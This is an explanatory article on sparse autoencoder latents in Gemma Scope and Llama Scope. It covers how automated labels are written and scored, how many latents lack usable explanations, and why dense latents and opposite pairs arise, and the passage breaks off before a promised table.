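# Latents without a usable explanation in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

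## What are Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and how do their latents get labels?

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that researchers use to study what happens inside larger ones. An SAE takes the numbers that a language model computes at a given point in a text and rewrites them as a short list of active units, called latents. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, and later that year a group from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Together they contain over 50 million latents, too many for people to label by hand, so other language models write a short description, or label, of the text on which each latent is active. This often works well, but for some latents, no label produced so far predicts when the latent is active, and it is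 unclear whether the latent stands for anything.

### Why not just read the neurons?

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through this stream. The numbers computed at any point in the model are called activations.

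Collecting the text on which a single neuron is strongly active and looking for a theme usually doesn't reveal what the neuron's activations mean, because neurons tend to fire in varied contexts with no apparent connection (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*). The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is the starting point of *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). According to this hypothesis, a model represents each feature of the text as a direction in the space of activations, and it has more features than dimensions. This works as long as only a few features are present at once, but no single coordinate belongs to any one feature. If the hypothesis is right, we should look for a much larger set of directions, only a handful of which are active on any token.

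An SAE is a way of searching for such a set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two equations, where x is the activation vector:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces one number per latent. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves none negative. The second line, the decoder, uses the remaining numbers to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Each latent i has a direction d_i, which is one column of W_dec, and x̂ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping few latents active. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately say "latent" instead of "feature" because a latent is something the SAE learned, which may or may not match a feature of the language model.

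An SAE's width is the number of latents it has. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, and L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The firing frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, so the average latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by width. For example, the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, the public site that hosts labels for both suites, lists an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80. The average latent in that SAE fires on roughly 0.5% of tokens. A dense latent, which is one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, fires at least twenty times as often.

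### Two ways of keeping latents quiet

The suites use different activation functions σ. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own threshold θ, learned during training. If a latent's threshold is 3, a value of 2.9 becomes zero and a value of 3.1 stays 3.1. The training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀, where the second term counts the active latents and λ sets how heavily each one is penalized. The number of active latents isn't fixed and can vary from token to token.

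Llama Scope trained its SAEs with TopK, which keeps the K strongest latents on each token (here K is 50) and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity directly, so there is no sparsity penalty to tune. The drawback is that a latent can be set to zero merely because 50 others were stronger on that token. Llama Scope therefore converted the SAEs after training, replacing the ranking with a threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active per token on average, rather than exactly 50 on every token. The released SAEs thus behave like JumpReLU SAEs, although they learned their latents under TopK.

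He et al. also used firing frequency to check whether training had gone well. Their rules of thumb, based on experience, were that about 10% of latents should fail to fire in 100,000 tokens and fewer than 2% should fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

### What is in the suites

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), plus three layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and about a million latents, and only a few layers have the widest SAEs. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million latents in total. There are over 2,000 SAEs if versions at different sparsity levels are counted. Training took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues add that many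 of the latents probably overlap, so the 30 million latents probably don't represent 30 million different concepts.

Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths (32K and 128K latents), with about 21 million latents in total. The count includes the transcoders at the fourth site, which are not strictly SAEs. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so it imitates the MLP's computation, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs its own input.

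*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to Gemma 3, with SAEs and transcoders on every layer of five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The training also penalizes latents that fire very often.

### Writing a label and testing it

The basic labeling method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for SAEs and applied it to Gemma Scope. Latent 3031 at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B is an easy example to follow through the method.

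Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly, leaving out the special token that opens each passage. Latent 3031, for example, fired in a sentence that begins "I spoke with her, and she had this awesome opportunity". For each latent, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fired, marked the tokens it fired on, and listed how strongly it fired on each. They then gave the snippets to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with these markings and strengths, and asked for a concise description of the pattern. The description for latent 3031 was "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence."

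That label is plausible, but a language model will write a plausible label for almost any set of snippets, so the label needs to be tested on other text. In detection scoring, a language model is given the label and a few new snippets, shuffled so that those where the latent fires are mixed with those where it doesn't, and judges whether the latent fires in each one. Latent 3031's label scored 0.95. Paulo and colleagues normally tested on 100 snippets of each kind, where that score would mean ten mistakes in 200. Labels assigned at random had a median score of 0.51, about what coin-flipping gives.

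Fuzzing applies the same test to individual tokens. The scorer sees snippets with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting is correct. Latent 3031 scored 0.88.

Simulation scoring, the original method from the OpenAI project, is more demanding. The scorer has to predict from the label how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation). Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with the same Llama scorer costs $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation, against about $590 for detection. Simulation can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Predictions from a label that mentions only "stop" can still correlate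 well with the real activations, because the usual test text contains few cases of "stop" where the latent stays off.

A single high score is weak evidence that a label is right, because the same label can score very differently on different tests. One latent in Gemma 2 9B has a label about web addresses with query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because telling a link from ordinary text is easier than guessing which parts of the link activate the latent. Another latent, with a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its label was specific enough to identify the right words once they were highlighted, but too vague to pick out the right snippets.

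A label's score also depends on which snippets the labelling model is given. One latent fires most strongly on "buffer" in its various senses, and more weakly on "buff" and the television character Buffy. When Paulo and colleagues gave the labelling model only the strongest examples, the label covered only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection. With examples from the whole range of strengths, the label also covered the weaker cases and scored 0.93. But the wider sample can also lower the score. For a latent about food and leftovers, it led to a confused label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest examples alone had led to a sensible label that scored 0.89. A low score may therefore be due to the latent or to the snippets used to label it.

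A usable explanation therefore has to predict the latent's firing well above chance across its whole range of activation, not only at its highest activations.

Llama Scope's own check does not reach that standard. He and colleagues sent the 20 strongest contexts for a latent to GPT-4o, which wrote a description and also graded how consistent the contexts were:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear pattern, no exceptions |
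| 4 | Clear pattern, one or two exceptions |
| 3 | Clear overall pattern, quite a few exceptions |
| 2 | Broad theme without much structure |
| 1 | No discernible pattern |

This procedure uses no new text and no text on which the latent is inactive. A score of 5 means that the strongest examples look alike to GPT-4o, but the description may not fit weaker ones, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge. A score of 1 is more informative because a latent with no pattern in its strongest examples is unlikely to have a clear one in weaker examples, though the pattern may lie in what the model outputs next rather than in the text it has read.

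### The labels on Neuronpedia

Most people encounter these latents on Neuronpedia. The page for latent 6451 in the layer-12 SAE described earlier is typical. It lists the label "numerical data related to scoring or evaluation metrics", written by GPT-4o-mini, and a firing frequency of 0.044%. It also lists the tokens that the latent promotes, which are found by multiplying the latent's direction d_i by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into next-token predictions. These tokens include "scores", "Scores" and "score", which fit the label even though the two come from quite different kinds of evidence.

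Many of the labels come from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, an adaptation of OpenAI's. It shows a language model the text on which a latent fires and the latent's activation on each token. This works fine for latents that represent the United Kingdom or people's surnames, but less well for latents that are best explained by the token that comes next. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a Gemma Scope transcoder latent that the older method labelled "citation numbers". The token after each activation peak was always an 8, and a newer method, which also shows the labelling model the following tokens and the tokens the latent promotes, labelled it "say 8". Lin acknowledges that the newer method may miss subtle patterns over longer stretches of text, because it often works from lists of tokens rather than full context.

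The choice of method can change the label entirely. Neuronpedia has five labels for latent 2 of the layer-20 SAE of Gemma 2 2B. Four concern recordings or interviews, while the fifth describes passive constructions with "was" and "were". The latent promotes "recording", "recordings" and "tape", so the fifth label probably reflects the grammar of the snippets instead of their topic. Sometimes the labelling process simply fails. Recent labels from Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, another of the newer methods, include the single letter "M" and a very long passage in which the labelling model goes over the lists of tokens repeatedly without reaching an answer.

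Testing is less consistent than labelling. Neuronpedia can score labels by fuzzing, and its *eleuther_fuzz* score is the average of the scorer's accuracy when the latent fires and its accuracy when the latent does not. For the layer-12 SAE, Neuronpedia reports an average label score of 0.83 over a sample of 1,000 latents. That figure came from a separate run with new labels and only 14 test snippets per latent, ten of them random. If it is a plain share of correct answers, a scorer that always answered "does not fire" would get about 0.71, provided that the latent was inactive in all ten random snippets. A score of 0.83 is therefore less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 0.5.

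Neuronpedia can also show a label that hasn't been tested. Latent 2878 of the layer-20 SAE fires on about 2% of tokens and promotes "and", "to" and "for". Neuronpedia shows three labels for it, one about code and formatting, one about tokens that come before numbers and abbreviations, and one about numbers and separators, each marked "No Scores". Cost is probably a large part of the reason. Lin and Chanin (2026) remark in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that labelling with a frontier model can be expensive and that scoring costs even more.

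## How many latents lack a usable explanation?

No one seems to have published a count for either suite. The closest figure comes from He and colleagues, who found about 10% of latents uninterpretable in a sample from Llama Scope. Their sample covered a small part of the suite and only the strongest activations of each latent, so 10% is a poor guide to the whole suite. Any count also depends on how good a label must be for a latent to be considered explained.

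### What counts as explained

Some latents never get a label because they fire too rarely to provide examples. Paulo and colleagues normally need 140 snippets to label and test a latent. But in their run of 10 million tokens, 30% of the latents in the average 131K-wide SAE for Gemma 2 9B fired 200 times or fewer. That share halved on text closer to the SAEs' training data.

Other latents get a label that is too vague to predict much. Latent 44 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B has a label that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". Almost any sentence contains a noun like that. The label scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing gets about 0.5. Neuronpedia has an even vaguer label for latent 5149 in the layer-25 SAE of Gemma 2 2B, about markers of "diversified, formal and narrative discourse". Another label for the same latent is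 about medical conditions, research studies and academic titles, and neither label has a score.

A label can also fit a latent's strongest activations and miss the rest. Latent 14186 in the same layer-25 SAE has nine labels on Neuronpedia, written by nine different models. Eight are about the start of a text or sentence, and most of those mention the BOS token, the special token that marks the beginning of a sequence. But the latent fires on 34.9% of tokens. Neuronpedia's test text consists of 128-token passages, so BOS tokens make up less than 1% of it. The eight labels may well be right about the peak, but they leave most of the latent's activity unexplained. (The ninth is about legal standards.)

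The label about feminine pronouns for latent 3031 is a usable explanation because it predicts the latent's firing well above chance, at both weak and strong activations. A latent is unexplained if no one has found a label that does this for it.

So "unexplained" means that no usable explanation has been found yet. Latent 584 in the layer-25 SAE has the label "SQL queries and related syntax" on Neuronpedia, again without a score. The tokens it promotes most are "Po", "po", "PO" and "Pok", so a label about the start of the next word might work much better. The latent would then count as explained, even though the SAE hadn't changed.

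The definition also doesn't specify how far above chance a label must score. Paulo and colleagues give the labels of eight latents that are active on one ordinary sentence, and they did not select these latents by score. Four of the labels have detection scores between 0.88 and 0.95, and the other four between 0.63 and 0.71. All eight latents count as explained if the pass mark is 0.6, but only four do if it is 0.75. Eight latents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much a count could change with the pass mark.

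### Four kinds that overlap

Four kinds of latent are especially likely to lack a usable explanation:

- Dense latents fire so often that the text they fire on has little in common.
- Position and first-token latents respond to where a token stands in the text, or to the BOS token, more than to what the text is about.
- Near-dead latents fire so rarely that a labelling run finds few or no examples.
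- Diffuse latents fire at ordinary rates on text with no discernible common pattern.

The counts for these kinds can't simply be added up, because many position latents are also dense. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes, one of which is latents that track position. Latent 14186 is dense and, judging by its labels, most active on the BOS token.

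Being in one of these groups doesn't mean that a latent is unexplained, either. Sun and colleagues found roles for some of the dense latents, though they say they have explained fewer than half of them.

Diffuse latents are the hardest to identify because the labelling model may have failed to see a pattern that exists. One latent at layer 24 has three labels on Neuronpedia, each from a different model. One label concerns education systems and health initiatives, another conversational filler, and the third dipping apples. The latent may have no pattern, or one that all three models missed.

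### Where Llama Scope's 10% comes from

He and colleagues took 128 latents from each of six SAEs, 768 in all. They used one TopK SAE and one "vanilla" SAE (an older design without a learned threshold or a ranking) from the residual stream at each of layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o graded each latent on the five-point scale, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. About 10% of the latents were graded uninterpretable.

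The sample doesn't support applying the 10% rate to all of Llama Scope's roughly 21 million latents, which would give about 2.1 million without a usable explanation. Only three of the six sampled SAEs are of the TopK type that Llama Scope uses, and the suite has 256 SAEs. Those three have about 98,000 latents together, or 0.5% of the suite's total. All three are 32K wide, while the 128K-wide SAEs hold 80% of the suite's latents. The sample also includes nothing from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or the transcoders.

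These gaps matter because label quality varies across SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that wider SAEs get higher label scores, which suggests that the 128K-wide SAEs might have a lower failure rate than the sample. They also found somewhat lower scores for MLP outputs than for the residual stream, and lower scores in the first few layers. Both results suggest a higher failure rate in parts of the suite that He and colleagues did not sample. It is unclear whether the effect of width is larger than these other effects.

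The estimate is rough even for the three SAEs. If 10% of 384 randomly chosen latents fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, and the range is wider for a hand-checked subset.

A bigger problem is that He and colleagues did not test weak activations. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples are less accurate for weak activations. So the share of latents without a usable explanation in the sampled SAEs is probably above 10%, although a few of the latents that failed may have a clear pattern in what the model outputs next.

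### The ratings behind Gemma Scope

The interpretability ratings in the Gemma Scope paper come from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a slightly earlier study by much the same team. The study compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, each with 131K latents, trained on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

In the human part of the study, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 latents. For each latent, they saw examples from its full range of activation and decided whether it was mostly monosemantic (had a single meaning). They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" and added a short explanation where they could.

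This check is stricter than Llama Scope's because it included weak activations. But no one tested the raters' explanations on new text, and only 135 of the 405 latents came from JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chart the share of each answer without stating the numbers. They conclude that people find the three designs about equally interpretable.

The automated part was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote a label for each latent and then tested it by simulation scoring. It predicted the latent's activations on the same sequences it had used to write the label. The real activations were hidden during this test, but a label that fits only those sequences could still score well.

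Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the same procedure on an SAE with random weights. Its labels did markedly worse, but their average correlation was still clearly above zero, so a positive score is not enough to show that a latent is explained. They also point out that scores vary a lot within each group, which the averages don't show. A count of unexplained latents would have to come from the low end of each group's scores.

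### Is there a full count anywhere?

Neuronpedia's figure of 0.83 for the layer-12 SAE of Gemma 2 2B is an average over a sample, not a count. The run had a "dead latent threshold" of 15, which presumably means it skipped latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens.

An average score of 0.83 is compatible with very different shares of unexplained latents. If every unexplained latent scores 0.71, roughly the baseline for this test, then the unexplained share is 14% when the explained latents average 0.85 and 50% when they average 0.95.

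Paulo and colleagues released labels for several sets of Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and for 262K-wide SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B that are not part of Llama Scope. They compared labelling methods on a little over 500 latents. This comparison shows which methods work better, but it doesn't measure how many of the released labels fail.

Testing every label would be expensive, but a sample is cheap enough to score that cost doesn't justify having no estimate. Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling at $200 per million latents. At their prices, all of Llama Scope would cost about $4,200 to label and $124,000 to score by detection. Scoring a sample of about 10,000 latents, 40 from each of the 256 SAEs, would cost about $60, plus the computing needed to collect their activations. For any given pass mark, this sample would give the share of labels that pass across the whole suite to within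 about one percentage point.

### Why a good average can hide bad latents

Even a proper random sample of latents would answer only one version of the question, because it gives every latent the same weight, whether it fires on a third of all tokens or on one in a million. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that this is misleading. Someone who runs text through the model and looks at the active latents will see the frequent ones repeatedly, so an unexplained latent does more harm if it fires often.

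Their remedy is to weight each latent's score by its firing frequency. If s_i is the label score of latent i, p_i is its firing frequency and M is the width of the SAE, the two averages are:

uniform average = (1/M) Σ s_i

frequency-weighted average = Σ p_i s_i / Σ p_i

The second average is the expected label score when one picks at random from all the occasions on which any latent fires.

Smith and colleagues use a hypothetical SAE to show that latents can be easy to label without contributing to reconstruction. Nearly all of its latents stand for specific bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens, so they are easy to label. The few others, one for each dimension of the input, do all the reconstruction of the activations.

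For example, suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents and the model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, as Llama-3.1-8B does. Then 4,096 latents do the reconstruction and the other 126,976 are bigram latents. Suppose also that the bigram labels score a perfect 1 and the others score 0.5, which is chance. The uniform average is 0.98, so the SAE appears almost fully explained even though no one can explain how it reconstructs anything. The frequency-weighted average is barely above 0.5, because on a typical token one bigram latent might be active alongside all 4,096 of the others.

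No real SAE is this extreme, but uniform sampling does miss the frequent latents in practice. Smith and colleagues mention in a footnote that their earlier work sampled latents uniformly and applied a low-frequency cutoff, because some latents had too little data. The cutoff deliberately excludes near-dead latents, and uniform sampling usually misses dense ones because they are so rare. In the 131K-wide residual-stream SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined, fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense, which is at most 78 per SAE. At that rate, a uniform sample of 405 latents, the size of the human study, would contain 0.24 dense latents on average, and most such samples would contain none.

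The choice of average also affected the results when Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs on a chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but with frequency weighting, nearly all the designs scored worse as L0 rose. Within individual SAEs, latents that fired more often tended to score lower at every level of sparsity.

Frequency weighting can also mislead, because it hides rare latents that lack an explanation. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 counts for a ten-thousandth as much as one that fires on a tenth of tokens, so thousands of unexplained rare ones would hardly affect the average. This would be a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare but important concept. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

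### A worked case at layer 25

Dense latents, which are active on many tokens, are a small share of the latents in the layer-25 SAE of Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that raise or lower the probability of tokens starting with a particular letter. They say these are 20% of the SAE's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105 out of 16,384, or 0.6%.

They also found that about 0.4% of the SAE's latents align with directions that have little direct effect on the next-token prediction. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and they make up 40% of all the dense latents. From these figures, the SAE has roughly 120 dense latents in total, which is close to 105 given the rounding.

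Dense latents are defined as those that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, so the 105 dense latents supply at least ten of the active latents on an average token. According to Neuronpedia, this SAE has an average of 116 active latents per token (its L0). So 0.6% of the latents account for at least 9% of the activity, and probably a good deal more, because some fire far more often than the minimum. Latent 14186, for example, fires on more than a third of tokens.

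The table shows how this could affect an average label score, assuming that labels for dense latents score 0.5 and all others score 0.85.

| Average firing frequency of the dense latents | Dense latents active per token | Share of L0 | Uniform average score | Frequency-weighted average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the minimum) | 10.5 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 21 | 18% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 27% | 0.85 | 0.75 |

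A score of 0.5 for every dense latent is probably too low, because Sun and colleagues could explain some of them. But even if all 105 had perfect labels, the uniform average would still round to 0.85.

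## Why do some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens?

One of the two main explanations is that dense latents are a by-product of training. A few latents that are nearly always on improve the reconstruction a little, and the training penalty does too little to prevent them. The other explanation is that the model holds some information that is relevant at almost every token, such as the token's position in the text, so latents that track it have to fire often. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a 2025 workshop paper by Stolfo and coauthors, called the choice between them an open question. Later evidence suggests that both are partly right, because the model does seem to hold such information, but how an SAE divides it among latents depends on the training.

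### What the sparsity penalty charges for

Because Gemma Scope's training loss charges λ for each active latent, a latent with firing frequency p_i adds λp_i on average, and the whole SAE pays

λ · E[L0] = λ Σ p_i = λ M p̄

where M is the width and p̄ is the mean firing frequency. Smith and colleagues point out that only the mean matters here, so the penalty is the same however unevenly the firing is spread. Four latents that each fire on 25% of tokens cost λ in total. If one of them fires on 97% of tokens and the other three on 1% each, they still cost λ.

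The same is true when training adjusts a single latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how the expected loss changes with the latent's threshold θ_i:

∂E[loss]/∂θ_i = (E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] − λ) · g_i(θ_i)

Here π_i is the latent's value before thresholding, g_i is the probability density of that value, and I_i measures how much the reconstruction error rises when a value right at the threshold drops to zero. The threshold settles where the bracket is zero, so activations just above it reduce the reconstruction error by λ on average. The latent's overall firing frequency doesn't appear in this condition, so a latent can fire on 40% of tokens if it reduces the error by at least λ on that many.

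TopK training also doesn't control how firing is spread across latents. With K set to 50, as in Llama Scope, the firing frequencies always add up to 50, and in principle 50 latents could fire on every token while the rest never fired. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for solutions of this kind, in which the SAE learns the K directions that explain the most variance. In GPT-2 small, which uses vectors of 768 numbers, many dense latents began to appear at a K of about 256, and the effect was much stronger at 512. Llama Scope's K of 50 is very small relative to its vectors of 4,096 numbers, so this is unlikely to explain its dense latents.

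This argument explains why the penalty doesn't prevent dense latents, but not why they form. A dense latent still has to reduce the reconstruction error on a large share of tokens, so the activations must contain something for it to reconstruct. The penalty argument is compatible with both explanations.

### Which SAE designs have them

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consistently found more dense latents in their JumpReLU (Gemma Scope's design) and TopK (Llama Scope's) residual-stream SAEs than in their Gated ones, although the share of dense latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs.

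A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is. If the two computations share their weights, it can represent exactly the same functions as a JumpReLU SAE, so the designs differ mainly in how they are trained. Gated SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the activations instead of their number. A latent that fires both often and strongly therefore adds a lot to the penalty, which may be why Gated SAEs have fewer dense latents.

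This is good evidence for the by-product explanation, because changing the training loss changes the number of dense latents even though the model is the same. But Gated SAEs have about as many latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs do, and considerably more when L0 is higher. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may split what would be one dense latent into several that fire less often.

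Gated SAEs also reconstruct activations less accurately than JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues think it plausible that Gated SAEs are already close to the best an SAE can do without dense latents. If so, dense latents capture information that rarer latents can't reconstruct with as few active latents.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small by hand. Among the ten densest, they often found two that pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity close to −1). The less frequent one always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that such pairs are symptoms of optimization failure, where the denser latent sometimes fires when it shouldn't and the opposite latent cancels it out.

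A simpler explanation is that a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity along one direction, with a value of 3 on some tokens and −3 on others. One latent can add three times its direction but can't subtract it, so the SAE needs a second latent that points the other way. *AbsTopK* (2025) and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both attribute such pairs of latents to this constraint and propose SAEs with signed activations, which need only one latent per direction.

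*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out when an SAE should split a variable across two latents. If activations can't be negative and the sparsity penalty is very small, the optimal SAE uses one latent for a variable that is active less than half the time and an opposite pair for a variable that is active more often. Simulations confirmed the threshold. On this theory, an SAE should produce an opposite pair when the model itself contains a dense variable.

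If the two latents in a pair cancel each other, they must fire on the same token, but if one represents positive values and the other negative values, they must fire on different tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and coauthors, found that most dense latents have an opposite partner and that the partners never fire together. This is strong evidence against cancellation as a general explanation, though cancellation may still explain some of the pairs in GPT-2. It also fits the firing frequencies usually reported for dense latents, 10% to 50%, because the frequencies of two latents that never fire together can't add up to more than 100%.

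Sun and colleagues measured the pairing with an antipodality score:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

Here e_i is the latent's row of encoder weights and d_i is its decoder direction. If another latent is exactly opposite in both, the two cosines are −1 and the score is 1. If every other latent is unrelated, the score is near 0. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

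The score rises strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. If the two cosines are equal, a score of 0.9 means that each is about −0.95, so the vectors in each pair are about 18 degrees from exactly opposite. The trend held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

Dense latents can also exist without opposites. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic looked for opposite pairs among the dense latents of a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers, and found none. The two latents that seemed most complementary in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic's explanation is that a transcoder's latents represent transformations, and there is no reason for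 these to come in opposites. Dense latents remained even though the transcoder had 30 million latents, enough that one might expect training to break every dense latent into many rarer ones. Anthropic found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest.

### Removing the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested the by-product explanation most directly, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained their own TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and identified its dense latents. The directions of these latents span a subspace, which contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of them. Sun and colleagues subtracted from each activation x its projection Px onto this subspace, then trained a new SAE on the remainder, x − Px.

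For comparison, they picked an equal number of non-dense latents, removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the original activations, and trained a third SAE. They ran the experiment at SAE widths of 16,384 and 32,768 and measured firing frequencies on 100 million tokens.

The SAE trained without the dense subspace developed very few dense latents at either width. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared. The SAE trained without the non-dense subspace had many more, so deleting directions is not enough by itself to make dense latents rare.

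The comparison is fair in terms of the number of directions, because the comparison SAE probably lost more of them. Dense latents tend to pair up along the same line, so 100 of them might span little more than 50 dimensions, while 100 other latents could span close to 100.

But it probably lost much less of the variation in the activations. Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether dense latents depend on what these directions represent or only on how much the activations vary along them. A comparison that removed the same amount of variance would help settle this.

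The same experiment might also give a different result at an earlier layer, such as layer 12. Layer 25 is the model's last layer, and the number of dense latents rises in the last two layers. The subspace they span there is quite different from the one they span in the middle layers.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether longer training removes dense latents. In each SAE in the experiment, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so they aren't a temporary effect. This is only weak evidence against the by-product explanation, because a flaw that lowers the training loss would also persist.

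Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give an example of such a flaw in *Sparse but Wrong*. They trained SAEs on artificial data made from 50 known features. The most frequent feature was active on about a third of inputs, and an average of 11 features were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. With an L0 of 5, the latents mixed correlated features, and the latents for frequent features were especially badly affected.

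More training wouldn't have fixed this, because the mixed latents gave a better reconstruction. Their mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If that is true of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a dense latent may respond to a real dense feature but represent it poorly.

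### The same subspace, different latents

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents.

Individual latents often change with the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in a 131K-wide SAE for Llama 3 8B. But latents that fire more often are usually more stable, at least at ordinary frequencies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. Latents that reappeared in nearly every run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in almost none. So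 ordinary seed dependence probably doesn't fully explain the instability of dense latents.

The recurrence of the subspace is good evidence that it comes from the model. The roughly 105 dense latents at layer 25 span at most that many of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap very little. Sun and colleagues also found that the dense subspaces at layers 10 to 22 overlap substantially, even though each layer's SAE was trained separately. Random sets of 100 non-dense latents from different layers were nearly perpendicular.

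Even if a subspace is stable, the individual latents in it may not be meaningful units. Suppose the model stores two quantities, a and b, along perpendicular directions u and v, so that the activation is au + bv. An SAE could learn u and v, or it could learn the diagonals, (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. The diagonals reconstruct the activation perfectly, but their latents track a + b and a − b instead of a and b.

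The sparsity penalty strongly favors the true directions when the quantities are rare. If only a is present, the true directions need one active latent, while the diagonals need two. If a and b are both present on every token, either choice needs two. The table shows how the penalty changes with the share of tokens on which each quantity is present, assuming a and b occur independently. It ignores thresholds and counts one active latent from each opposite pair.

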